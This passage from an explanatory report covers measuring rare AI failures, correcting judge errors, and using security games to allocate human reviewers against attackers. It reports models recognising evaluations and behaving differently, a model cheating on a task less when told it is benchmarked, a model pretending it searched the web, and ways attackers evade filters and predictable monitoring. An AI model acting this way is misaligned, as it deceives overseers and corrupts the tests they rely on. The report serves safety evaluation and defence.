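- halving the odds is enough evidence,
- the trials are approximately independent,
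- the definition of failure stays fixed,
- and nobody will run more than 100,000 prompts.

The last assumption is the testing budget, which OpenAI's measurement already exceeds. With 700,000 trials, the limit would fall to about 0.0002%. A stricter standard of evidence would raise it. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the two rates equally likely. The regulator would need the odds of the higher rate to fall by a factor of 100, and 100,000 clean prompts can lower them that far only for rates above about 0.009%.

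These limits apply to fixed sets of prompts. A red team can provide more evidence per trial if it succeeds far more often against unsafe models than against safe ones. Kaur also points out that comparing two models takes more data than putting a limit on one model's rate. An evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

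### How judge errors swamp rare failures

Let $\alpha$ be the true failure rate, TPR the share of real failures that the judge catches (its sensitivity), and FPR the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, and the judge catches 90% of failures but also flags 1% of harmless outputs. Out of 100,000 outputs, 100 are failures, and the judge flags 90 of them along with 999 of the 99,900 harmless outputs. The measured rate is about 1.09%, roughly eleven times the true rate, and only about one flag in twelve is correct. If the developer then halved the true rate, the measured rate would fall only to about 1.04%.

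When failures are rare, false positives cause most of the error in the measured failure rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that the relative error they cause grows with the false positive rate divided by the true failure rate, here a factor of ten, while missed failures can only lower the measured rate by a fixed proportion.

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out this correction, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

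$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

In the example, the correction recovers the 0.1% failure rate only because the error rates are exactly right. If the evaluator put the false positive rate at 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected failure rate would be 0.21%, and at 1.1% it would be negative. Measuring the false positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 outputs known to be harmless. The correction is also unstable for weak judges, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes, because the denominator is then close to zero.

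People can often save work by reviewing only the outputs the judge flags. In the example, they would review 1,089 outputs instead of 100,000 and remove nearly all the false positives, but they would not find the failures the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge for AI agents that carry out transactions with customers and found that it caught only about 20% of the defects. In one part of the study the judge flagged nothing, and the paper concludes that a result of zero doesn't set an upper limit on the true defect rate unless people have independently checked some outputs.

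If an evaluator knew that a judge caught one failure in five and never raised a false alarm, zero flags in $n$ outputs would put the failure rate below about $15/n$, rather than the $3/n$ that would apply if the judge caught every failure. Estimating how many failures a judge misses also requires measuring a rare event, because few unflagged outputs are failures. If people check 3,000 unflagged outputs and find no failures, they can conclude only that fewer than about 0.1% of unflagged outputs are failures.

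### Estimating failures too rare to count

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Several newer methods deliberately make failures more common, then calculate how rare they really are.

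*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, uses importance sampling to estimate the probability that a model responds harmfully to a single query.

1. The evaluator makes an unsafe version of the model. One way is to record the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless examples, take the average difference, and add a multiple of it while the model writes.
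2. The evaluator brings this version closer to the original, for example by letting it write only the first few words before the original takes over. A trial on some of the queries helps to choose the settings.
3. The unsafe version produces $k$ responses, and a judge marks each one as harmful ($h=1$) or harmless ($h=0$).
4. The evaluator weights each harmful response by its probability under the original model, $p(x)$, divided by its probability under the unsafe version, $q(x)$, and averages over all the responses:

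$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

For example, suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives it once in five. Among 500 responses from the unsafe version, about 100 will be harmful. Each harmful response has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 1/2,000, so the estimate is $100/2{,}000/500$, or 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. In 500 responses from the original model, the evaluator would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

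In tests on small open models, Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method can fail if the original model produces some kind of harmful response that the unsafe version almost never produces. Most estimates will then be too low, and an occasional one will be far too high because the rare response is weighted very heavily when it does appear. The evaluator also needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use the method on most commercial models.

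In autumn 2026, Yang, Mittal and colleagues extended the approach in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* by training the model's weights to make the event more likely, without needing any examples of it. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. In their most verifiable tests, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. But those tests used small models and events with a known probability, such as the appearance of particular words, and the estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 16 even after training.

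Safety training changes a model's word probabilities. Reichherzer and colleagues apply that change in reverse until failures are common, measure the failure rate there, and extrapolate back to the trained model. With about 1,000 judged responses, they estimated rates down to about 0.001%, and 37 of their 41 estimates fell within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. An evaluator needs the model from both before and after safety training, which developers have but customers usually don't.

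In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event through a series of milder ones, and need only the ability to send prompts. If one prompt in ten produces a long response, and one in ten of those produces a very long one, the probability of a very long response is 1%. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4, write excessively long responses. However, they generate the prompts artificially, and they warn that the results can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

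The choice of inputs matters as much for these methods as for simple counting. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 gave a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% for the worst of 25 versions. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) therefore applies importance sampling to the inputs, focusing on those where a model is likely to fail. It found that models with more than 99.9% accuracy still had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of 2.4.

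Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to forecast the most dangerous query in a much larger deployment. They first estimate the probability that each test query produces the harmful behaviour, even if it has not done so yet. They then fit a line to the ten highest probabilities, using a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. If $p_n$ is the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds, the line is

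$$-\ln(-\ln p_n) \approx a + b\ln n$$

Suppose one query in 100 has at least a 0.0001% chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.01% chance. Then $-\ln p_n$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and on this line it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in $n$. The forecast is about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

Among forecasts about misuse that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the actual value. In the main tests, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. To save computation, those tests mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence in place of the probability of any harmful answer. The method also assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so it does not cover attackers who adapt.

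### How a rate goes out of date

A correct failure rate becomes wrong when the input distribution changes, as it did for the invented assistant when kind C grew to 1% of requests. An evaluator who recorded the rate for each kind of request can work out the new total from a fresh count of the requests:

$$0.90\times 0.01\% + 0.09\times 0.1\% + 0.01\times 20\% \approx 0.22\%$$

An evaluator who kept only the overall figure has to repeat the test.

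Williams and colleagues found such changes in real traffic. The rate of a typical kind of failure varied more from week to week under one model than it changed when OpenAI replaced that model with the next. OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during these periods, so a changing mix of requests may not explain all of the variation.

To predict a new model's failure rates, researchers took users' conversations with the previous model and had the new one write the next response. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many.

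The researchers traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and the real environment. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In these releases, changes in what users asked caused less forecast error than the unrealistic test setup did. But the releases were only a few months apart, and the researchers caution that users could make quite different requests of a model with major new abilities.

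### When the model recognises the test

Many tests are easy to tell apart from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real traffic. It often recognised the tests by exam-style questions and similar cues. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or may not change its behaviour when it does. If it does both, the rule of three no longer holds.

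Suppose there is a probability $h$ that a model recognises a whole set of prompts as a test and behaves perfectly throughout. The results are then not independent, because they all depend on whether it recognised the test. The probability of a clean result is

$$h + (1-h)(1-p)^n$$

As $n$ grows, the second term approaches zero but $h$ remains. If $h$ is 20%, even a very unsafe model has at least a 20% chance of a clean result, so no number of prompts can give 95% confidence that a model is safe.

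The model might instead recognise test prompts individually. The trials could still be independent, but most would provide no evidence about real use. If the model recognised 99% of the prompts and always behaved well on those, a clean result would put the failure rate on unrecognised inputs below about $300/n$, rather than $3/n$.

Recognizing a test does not always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions changed the results in opposite directions.

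*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that tempted it to cheat, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task.

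Developers could run such comparisons themselves. Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice it made. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell whether to correct the published rates up or down.

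Replaying real conversations removes most of the cues that a model could use to recognize a test. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones. But replays include only situations that have already come up with users, so evaluators still have to stage the rarer and more dangerous ones. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of samples from staged alignment tests, compared with 0.12% in real traffic.

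## Setting up and solving the attacker-defender game

A developer with only a few people to review its AI system's actions must decide which actions they will review. As with the three sites described earlier, the best choice against random failures can be a poor one against an attacker. Game theorists call this a security game, in which a defender divides limited protection among several targets and an attacker chooses which to attack. In a Stackelberg security game, the attacker sees the defender's plan before choosing a target.

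### The parts of a security game

Setting up and solving the game takes six steps.

1. List the players and what each of them wants. If there may be several kinds of attacker, give each kind its own payoffs and a probability of turning up.
2. List the targets that the attacker can choose between, such as airport terminals or the channels through which requests reach an AI system.
3. Count the defensive resources, such as guards or reviewers, and note any limits on where each can go.
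4. Estimate what an attack on each target is worth to each side, with and without a resource there.
5. Decide who moves first and what the other side sees before it moves.
6. Solve for the coverage of each target, meaning the probability that a resource is watching it, and draw each day's schedule at random to match.

Step 4 produces four numbers for each target $t$. The defender's payoff from an attack is $U_d^c(t)$ if a resource covers the target and $U_d^u(t)$ if none does, and the attacker's payoffs are $U_a^c(t)$ and $U_a^u(t)$. Coverage has to help the defender and hurt the attacker. If the coverage of the target is $c_t$, the expected payoffs from an attack on it are

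$$U_d(t) = c_t\,U_d^c(t) + (1-c_t)\,U_d^u(t) \qquad U_a(t) = c_t\,U_a^c(t) + (1-c_t)\,U_a^u(t)$$

Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues (2012), in *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, give an example in which the defender gets 5 for stopping an attack and −20 for missing one, while the attacker gets −10 for failing and 30 for succeeding. At 75% coverage, the attacker's expected payoff is zero, so an attacker who can also get zero by staying home has no reason to attack.

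In this model, payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether a resource is there. This assumption makes large games much easier to solve. There are about 17 trillion ways to assign ten reviewers to 100 channels, but the defender only needs to find 100 coverage probabilities, one for each channel. The assumption fails if attacks build on each other, for example if a password stolen through one channel makes an attack on another more damaging.

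### One reviewer and two channels

Suppose one reviewer can watch either of two channels. An unwatched attack harms the developer by 10 units on channel 1 and 5 units on channel 2. A watched attack does no harm, because the reviewer stops it. The attacker wants to do as much harm as possible, so this is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss.

The attacker can exploit any predictable plan. If the reviewer always watches channel 1, the attacker uses channel 2 and causes a loss of 5. If the reviewer always watches channel 2, the attacker uses channel 1 and causes a loss of 10. Alternating on a fixed schedule also allows a loss of 10, because the attacker can wait for a day when the reviewer is watching channel 2.

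The developer can do better by choosing the channel at random. Let $c$ be the probability that the reviewer watches channel 1. An attack there has an expected cost of $10(1-c)$, and an attack on channel 2 costs $5c$, since channel 2 is unwatched whenever the reviewer is on channel 1. The game value is

$$V = \min_c\, \max\{\,10(1-c),\; 5c\,\}$$

The first cost falls as $c$ rises and the second grows, so the larger of the two is lowest where they are equal:

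$$10(1-c) = 5c \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \tfrac{2}{3}, \quad V = \tfrac{10}{3} \approx 3.33$$

The reviewer should watch channel 1 two thirds of the time and channel 2 one third of the time. The developer could publish these probabilities without losing anything, because the attacker's expected payoff is 3.33 on either channel. Only the channel drawn each day has to stay secret, because an attacker who knew it would do more damage.

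Now suppose there is no attacker, and incidents come by chance, 10% of them on channel 1 and 90% on channel 2. The expected loss per incident is

$$0.1\times 10(1-c) + 0.9\times 5c = 1 + 3.5c$$

This is lowest when $c$ is zero, so the reviewer should watch only channel 2, for a loss of 1 per incident.

| Plan | Loss per incident if chance picks the channel | Loss per attack if an informed attacker picks |
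|---|---|---|
| Watch only channel 1 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| Watch only channel 2 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Half the time on each | 2.75 | 5.00 |
| Two thirds on channel 1, one third on channel 2 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

The best plan against chance is the worst one against an informed attacker. The game solution loses 3.33 in both cases because it makes the loss the same for both channels, so it doesn't matter whether chance or an attacker picks the channel. If there is no attacker, the developer loses 2.33 more per incident than necessary. A developer who expects both chance incidents and attacks has to weigh that extra loss against how likely an attack is.

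With two channels, the best coverage happens to be proportional to the damage, but that is not a general rule. Suppose there are $m$ reviewers, any of whom can watch any channel, and an attack on channel $i$ costs $v_i$ if unwatched and nothing if watched. The game value is then the $V$ that satisfies

$$\sum_i \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{V}{v_i}\right) = m$$

and each term in the sum is the coverage of one channel. If the developer in the example adds a third channel where an attack costs 3, the lone reviewer should ignore it, because an attacker can already expect 3.33 elsewhere. If an attack on the third channel costs 5, the best coverage is 60%, 20% and 20%, and the game value is 4. Proportional coverage of 50%, 25% and 25% would lose 5.

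Reviewers also miss some attacks. If the reviewer in the two-channel example stops only 80% of attacks on the watched channel, the best plan is to watch channel 1 for 75% of the time, and the game value rises from 3.33 to 4.

### Why it can help to commit first

An attacker's gains may not match the developer's losses. Suppose the attacker gains 5 from an unwatched attack on channel 1 and 10 from one on channel 2, perhaps because channel 2 leads to something worth stealing, while the developer still loses 10 on channel 1 and 5 on channel 2. The game is no longer zero-sum, so the plan that makes the developer's expected losses equal across the two channels may not be the best one.

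A standard way to solve such a game is to take each target in turn, assume the attacker will choose it, and find the coverage that is best for the defender while keeping that target the attacker's best choice. The defender then picks the best of these results. Here the attacker prefers channel 2 when $10c > 5(1-c)$, or when $c$ is above one third. The developer then loses $5c$, which is at least 1.67, compared with at least 6.67 if the attacker chooses channel 1. The developer should therefore set $c$ just above one third, for a loss of about 1.67.

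This works only if the attacker knows the plan and expects the developer to stick to it. If both sides choose at the same time, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. In that equilibrium, the reviewer still watches channel 1 a third of the time, but the attacker now also uses channel 1 a third of the time, and the average loss is 3.33. The attacker can't always use channel 2, because the reviewer would then always watch it and leave channel 1 open. Committing to the plan rules out that response, so the attacker settles on channel 2, where an attack does less harm.

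The defender must be able to commit to probabilities for this to help. Ordóñez and colleagues point out that a player who had to commit to a single move in rock, paper, scissors would always lose. They add that committing to probabilities never leaves the defender worse off than in a Nash equilibrium. This guarantee assumes that an attacker who is indifferent between targets picks the one the defender prefers. The defender can usually bring this about by changing coverage slightly.

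In a basic security game, the attacker cannot vary the amount of effort. Zhuang and Bier let effort vary and found that stronger defences can lead the attacker either to give up, because attacks have become less worthwhile, or to try harder, to make up for the lower chance of success.

### When the order of moves does not matter

A defender often can't tell whether attackers have studied the defences. In a zero-sum game with finitely many options, this doesn't change the best plan, because the Stackelberg and Nash solutions are the same. In the first version of the two-channel game, the defender should cover channel 1 two thirds of the time whether or not the attacker has seen the plan.

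Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, showed that much of this also holds for security games that are not zero-sum. If any resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover any smaller part of that group, then any Stackelberg plan for the defender is also a Nash plan. The second version of the example meets this condition, and the coverage of channel 1 is one third under both solutions. The result applies only to the plan and not to the loss, which was 1.67 with commitment and 3.33 without it.

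Airport police checkpoints meet the condition because each covers one place. Air marshals do not naturally meet it, because a marshal who flies out also has to fly back. Korzhyk and colleagues use an invented example to show what can go wrong. One resource must cover either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together, and the defender would much prefer an attack on target 1 to an attack on target 2.

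If the defender commits first, it covers the first pair only half the time, to keep target 1 tempting enough to draw the attack. The defender's payoff is then 9.5. If both sides move at once, the defender always covers the first pair, because nobody would attack targets 3 and 4. The attacker then prefers target 2, and the defender's payoff is −2.

Such cases were very rare in Korzhyk and colleagues' experiments. The two solutions differed much more often when the attacker could hit several targets at once. This matters for AI systems because an attacker with a script can try many channels simultaneously. Simultaneous attacks also change the best plan in a zero-sum game. If the attacker in the first version could use both channels at once, the reviewer should watch channel 1 all the time, and the loss would be 5.

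### Airports, flights and ports

Three US security agencies have put these games into practice. *Security Applications* (Pita, Bellamane and colleagues) reports that police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a system called ARMOR since August 2007. It randomises the placement of vehicle checkpoints on roads into the airport and the patrols of dog teams in its terminals. The Federal Air Marshal Service began piloting IRIS, which assigns marshals to flights, in October 2009. The Coast Guard has used PROTECT to schedule boat patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011, and was testing it in New York by August 2012, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Resource Allocation Modeling Through Game Theory* (2012).

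The most detailed public evidence concerns ARMOR. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) calculated that three dog teams on an ARMOR schedule protected the airport better than six teams assigned to terminals with equal probability. But the calculation assumes the same payoffs and perfectly rational attacker as ARMOR does, so it can't show whether those assumptions are right.

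In laboratory experiments, paid volunteers played a game in which they tried to steal pirates' treasure, with varying amounts of information about how the pirates guarded it. ARMOR's schedules did better than uniform random ones in every condition. This is evidence that the method does not depend on a perfectly rational opponent, although people playing for small payments may not behave like terrorists.

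Evidence from the airport itself is harder to interpret. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints, in one case more than 20. Taylor and colleagues call these data encouraging but not conclusive. The police had previously run one checkpoint a day, but a larger budget let them run several at about the time they began using ARMOR. With more checkpoints, they would probably have found more guns under any schedule, and someone with a gun in the car is not necessarily planning to attack the airport.

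*PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) compared patrols in Boston before and after the Coast Guard adopted the new system. Patrols used to peak on one day of the week and drop off on another, and boats did not consistently visit the most valuable targets most often. Both problems went away under the new system. A Coast Guard team that plays the attacker judged that the patrols had become a better deterrent. Crews also reported more illicit activity, and one comment from the port's businesses was that "the Coast Guard seems to be everywhere, all the time". However, crews also received better guidance on how to patrol during the same period, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the schedule.

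None of these studies measures how many attacks the systems prevented. Attacks are too rare to measure this by counting them with and without the system. Suppose an airport can expect one attack every 20 years, and a new schedule halves that rate. The chance of five years without an attack is 78% under the old schedule and 88% under the new one. After five years without an attack, someone who initially thought the schedule was equally likely to work or do nothing should be only 53% confident that it works. It is also impossible to count the attackers whom the patrols deter. Switching the system off on some days would be unethical if it made the airport less safe, and live mock attacks can endanger the people who take part.

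The evaluations also come largely from the systems' developers. Milind Tambe, a computer scientist whose group built all three systems, co-wrote each of the studies above, and Coast Guard staff helped write the one on Boston. Kim and colleagues, again including Tambe, cite savings of more than $100 million for the US government. Those savings may be a good reason to use the systems, but they don't show how many attacks the systems stopped.

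There is still a good case that ARMOR improved on what it replaced. The police used to leave a checkpoint in place all day and follow a repeating sequence from one day to the next, which any patient observer could have learned. Randomising removes that weakness, but the evidence doesn't show how much this reduced the risk, or how much of the benefit came from solving a game rather than from being less predictable.

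AI developers could collect better evidence than this. Taylor and colleagues note that fraud is easier to study than terrorism because it is frequent, investigators can often recognise it afterwards, and companies can try several defences on live data. Much misuse of AI resembles fraud in these ways. Testers can also stage thousands of attacks on a copy of an AI system without putting anyone in danger.

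### Game models of AI oversight

Kim and colleagues propose using Stackelberg security games to decide where to direct limited oversight of AI. They suggest three uses. An auditor could use the games to decide which human feedback to recheck before it goes into training, in case someone has corrupted it. A company could use them to divide reviewers among fields such as coding and medicine, where errors differ in frequency and severity. An AI provider with several models could use them to decide which model to trust with which task.

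The idea fits the second use well, since reviewers and fields correspond closely to the reviewer and channels above. But the paper is a research proposal that solves no game and gives no payoffs for an actual AI system. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that payoffs would be hard to estimate. In feedback audits, for example, the auditor would need to know how much each corrupted item harms the finished model. In deployment, the list of possible tasks is open-ended, and the ways a model can fail may change quickly.

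They also use the adversary to represent nature. This wastes protection if the failures happen by chance and the developer has good data on them.

Kim and colleagues argue that it is conservative to assume attackers observe the audit plan, because a plan that works despite a partial leak will probably also work when attackers know less. This argument is sound in a zero-sum game. When the attacker's aims are not exactly opposed to the defender's, the plan may still be right, but the predicted loss can be too low. In the second version of the example, the developer would predict a loss of 1.67, but an attacker who had not seen the plan might cause a loss of 3.33.

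Of the other recent papers that apply game theory to attacks on language models, *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to computing a game value. It characterises the equilibria of a simplified game and derives a defence that is provably optimal within that game. However, its experiments measure how well a practical version of its attack works on real models, which does not give the game value for any of them.

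Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, define a full Stackelberg game between someone writing prompts and a model that answers them. They explain that nobody can compute its equilibrium because the number of possible prompts is unlimited. Instead, they sample prompts similar to the current one and call the situation a local equilibrium if the attacker's average success on them is low. But that average can be low even if one of the prompts always works. They report counts of successful jailbreaks with and without their defence, not game values.

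The papers on self-play training described earlier prove that a model is safe on average if training reaches an equilibrium. This is a result about the value of a game, and it applies to a real model only if someone shows that the model's training reached an equilibrium. Control evaluations are also structured like a game, in which a red team acts as an uncooperative model against a blue team's safeguards, but the result covers only the attacks and safeguards that the two teams tried.

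A developer can compute the value of a small game by measuring every available defence against every known attack. Suppose one filter misses 5% of attacks of type X and 25% of type Y, another misses 25% of X and 5% of Y, and the developer can run only one of them on each request. Either filter alone lets an informed attacker succeed 25% of the time. Choosing between them at random with equal odds cuts this to 15% per attempt, which is the game value for these two filters and two attacks. The value could rise with a new type of attack or fall with a better filter.

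### What if the payoffs are guesses?

The most common objection to these games, and a fair one, is that nobody knows the payoffs. According to Pita and colleagues, a game as large as the air marshals' may need hundreds of thousands of payoff values, though they found ways to ask experts for far fewer. For the port of Boston, a company of risk analysts supplied the values after considering economic damage, injuries and deaths. Zhuang and Bier expected their model to offer general insights rather than support specific decisions, partly because its inputs are hard to estimate.

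How much a wrong guess matters depends on what the guess is about. Suppose the developer in the first version of the example believes the costs are 10 and 5, and watches channel 1 two thirds of the time. The table shows what happens if the true costs are different.

| True cost on channel 1 | True cost on channel 2 | Best coverage of channel 1 | Game value | Worst-case loss under the developer's plan |
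|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 67% | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 20 | 5 | 80% | 4.00 | 6.67 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.50 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 5.00 | 6.67 |
| 20 | 10 | 67% | 6.67 | 6.67 |

If both costs are twice their estimates, the plan is still the best one, but the loss is twice what the developer expected. The developer therefore needs only the ratio between the costs to choose a plan, but needs their actual sizes to report a game value. Overestimating a cost never pushes the loss above the predicted 3.33. Underestimating one does, but the loss can't be more than double the prediction if no true cost is more than double its estimate.

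Taylor and colleagues tested ARMOR in a similar way. They multiplied all the police's losses from successful attacks by four, and the checkpoint schedules stayed the same or changed only slightly. This is a mild test because it leaves the ratios between those losses unchanged. Taylor and colleagues warn that arbitrary changes to the payoffs can change the best schedule arbitrarily.

Any division of the reviewer's time is best only for certain payoffs, so a developer who refuses to estimate the payoffs still makes an assumption about them. Splitting the time equally, for example, treats the two channels as equally important. If the possible losses from the two channels are actually 10 and 5, an equal split results in a loss of 5 instead of 3.33.

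Wrong guesses about what the attacker wants can be much more damaging. In the second version of the example, the developer watched channel 1 just over a third of the time because the attacker seemed to value it at 5 and channel 2 at 10. If the attacker actually values channel 1 at 5.5, it will attack there, and this 10% error will quadruple the expected loss, from about 1.67 to 6.67. The developer can allow for such errors by watching channel 1 for 40% of the time. This raises the expected loss from 1.67 to 2, but the attacker will stay on channel 2 unless it values channel 1 at more than 6.67.

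A developer who knows very little about the attacker's aims can ignore them and solve the zero-sum game using only its own losses. Watching channel 1 two thirds of the time limits the expected loss to 3.33 per attack, whatever the attacker wants. The Coast Guard's system also started from a zero-sum game, because modelling the attackers' separate aims would have required more information. The designers of the airport systems modelled attackers' aims separately, partly because a terrorist might count the publicity from a failed attack as a success.

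## Specifying what the attacker knows and can do

Even when a developer knows the payoffs exactly, the loss in the same game can be very different depending on what the attacker knows. In the zero-sum version of the two-channel game, an attack that the reviewer doesn't stop causes a loss of 10 on channel 1 and 5 on channel 2. The table shows the results for four attackers.

| The attacker | Best plan for the reviewer | Loss under that plan | Loss if the reviewer spends two thirds of the time on channel 1 |
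|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses channel 1, and the developer knows it | Always watch channel 1 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Picks a channel at random | Always watch channel 1 | 2.50 | 3.33 |
| Knows the coverage probabilities | Two thirds of the time on channel 1 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Sees where the reviewer is today | Always watch channel 1 | 5.00 | 6.67 |

An attacker who sees where the reviewer is will always use the other channel. The developer then loses 5 when the reviewer is on channel 1 and 10 when the reviewer is on channel 2, so the developer should keep the reviewer on channel 1 and accept the loss of 5. Choosing at random is worse, because every day on channel 2 leaves the more valuable channel open.

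Watching only channel 1 is the best plan against three of these attackers, but the loss is 0, 2.5 or 5 depending on which one the defender faces. Nobody can interpret such a figure without knowing the attacker model used to calculate it.

The same applies to the invented assistant that fails on 0.01% of requests of kind A, 0.1% of kind B and 20% of kind C. An attacker who sends whatever ordinary users send succeeds about 0.04% of the time, and one who knows that kind C is weak succeeds 20% of the time. An attacker who knows that the three kinds exist, but not which is weak, might pick one at random. The success rate is then

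$$\frac{0.01\% + 0.1\% + 20\%}{3} \approx 6.7\%$$

Kind C makes up one in a thousand ordinary requests but a third of this attacker's requests. Having a list of the kinds multiplies the attacker's success rate by about 170, while also knowing which kind to use only triples that rate.

### Four kinds of knowledge

Evaluators often call an attacker "white-box" if it has full access to the model, or "black-box" if it can only send inputs and see outputs. These labels are too coarse to specify an attacker, because an attacker can have several kinds of knowledge in any combination.

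An attacker may know the model's internals, mainly its weights, which are the numbers set during training. With the weights, an attacker can calculate which changes to an input make a harmful output more likely, and can practise attacks in private. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. For other models, an attacker would have to steal the weights or practise on a similar model.

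An attacker's knowledge of the defence is separate from their access to the model. Someone who has downloaded a model may know nothing about the filters a company has put around it, while a former employee may know what the filters look for but never have had the weights.

If the defence makes random choices, an attacker may know the probabilities without knowing the result. In the example of the developer with two filters, one filter misses 5% of the first type of attack and 25% of the second, and the other does the reverse. An attacker who knows only that the developer picks either filter with equal probability succeeds 15% of the time. But if the developer picks once per conversation instead of once per request, and the filters word their refusals differently, the attacker can tell from the first refusal which filter is running. The attacker can then use the type of attack that filter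 misses more often, and succeed 25% of the time for the rest of the conversation.

Attackers may also know the outcomes of earlier tries. The attacker who picked a kind of request at random could instead send ten of each, and would have an 89% chance of getting at least one harmful answer from kind C. How much an attacker learns from each try depends on the feedback. Attackers learn less from a bare refusal than from a message that names the rule the request broke, and someone who plants text on a web page may get no feedback.

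An attacker model should also state which inputs the attacker can change. Someone who emails a company's assistant controls part of what the assistant reads, but not the user's request or the company's standing instructions.

### Should evaluators assume that the design is known?

Cryptographers assume that the enemy knows everything about a system except the key, the secret value that each user chooses. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) traces this assumption to August Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who published six requirements for military ciphers in 1883. One was that it should cause no trouble if the enemy stole the system. Claude Shannon later restated the assumption as "the enemy knows the system".

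Under the principle, defenders assume that attackers have the design, but they need not publish it. The third row of the table above is based on this assumption. The coverage probabilities are part of the design, and the reviewer's place today is the key. Kerckhoffs also wanted keys to be easy to change, and Petitcolas concludes more generally that any secret may leak, so a system should have few secrets, all easy to replace. A developer who suspects a leak can draw a new schedule the same day, but designing a new filter may take months.

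One argument for the principle is that designs leak. *Invitation to Cybersecurity* lists mistakes, espionage, capture and reverse engineering as the usual ways this happens. If a company sells the same filter to many customers, an attacker can also get it by posing as a customer.

Many security experts argue that openness makes systems safer because outsiders find flaws and report them. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), which considers what this means for AI, acknowledges that much of this approach rests on folklore and institutional memory. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) made a formal argument using a model in which hackers choose which system to search for flaws. Good hackers report what they find so the owner can fix it, while bad ones exploit it or sell it, and usually gain more. A closed system takes more effort to search, so it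 mainly attracts hackers who expect a large reward, and these tend to be the bad ones. Park and Park proved that, if there are enough hackers, a bad one is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

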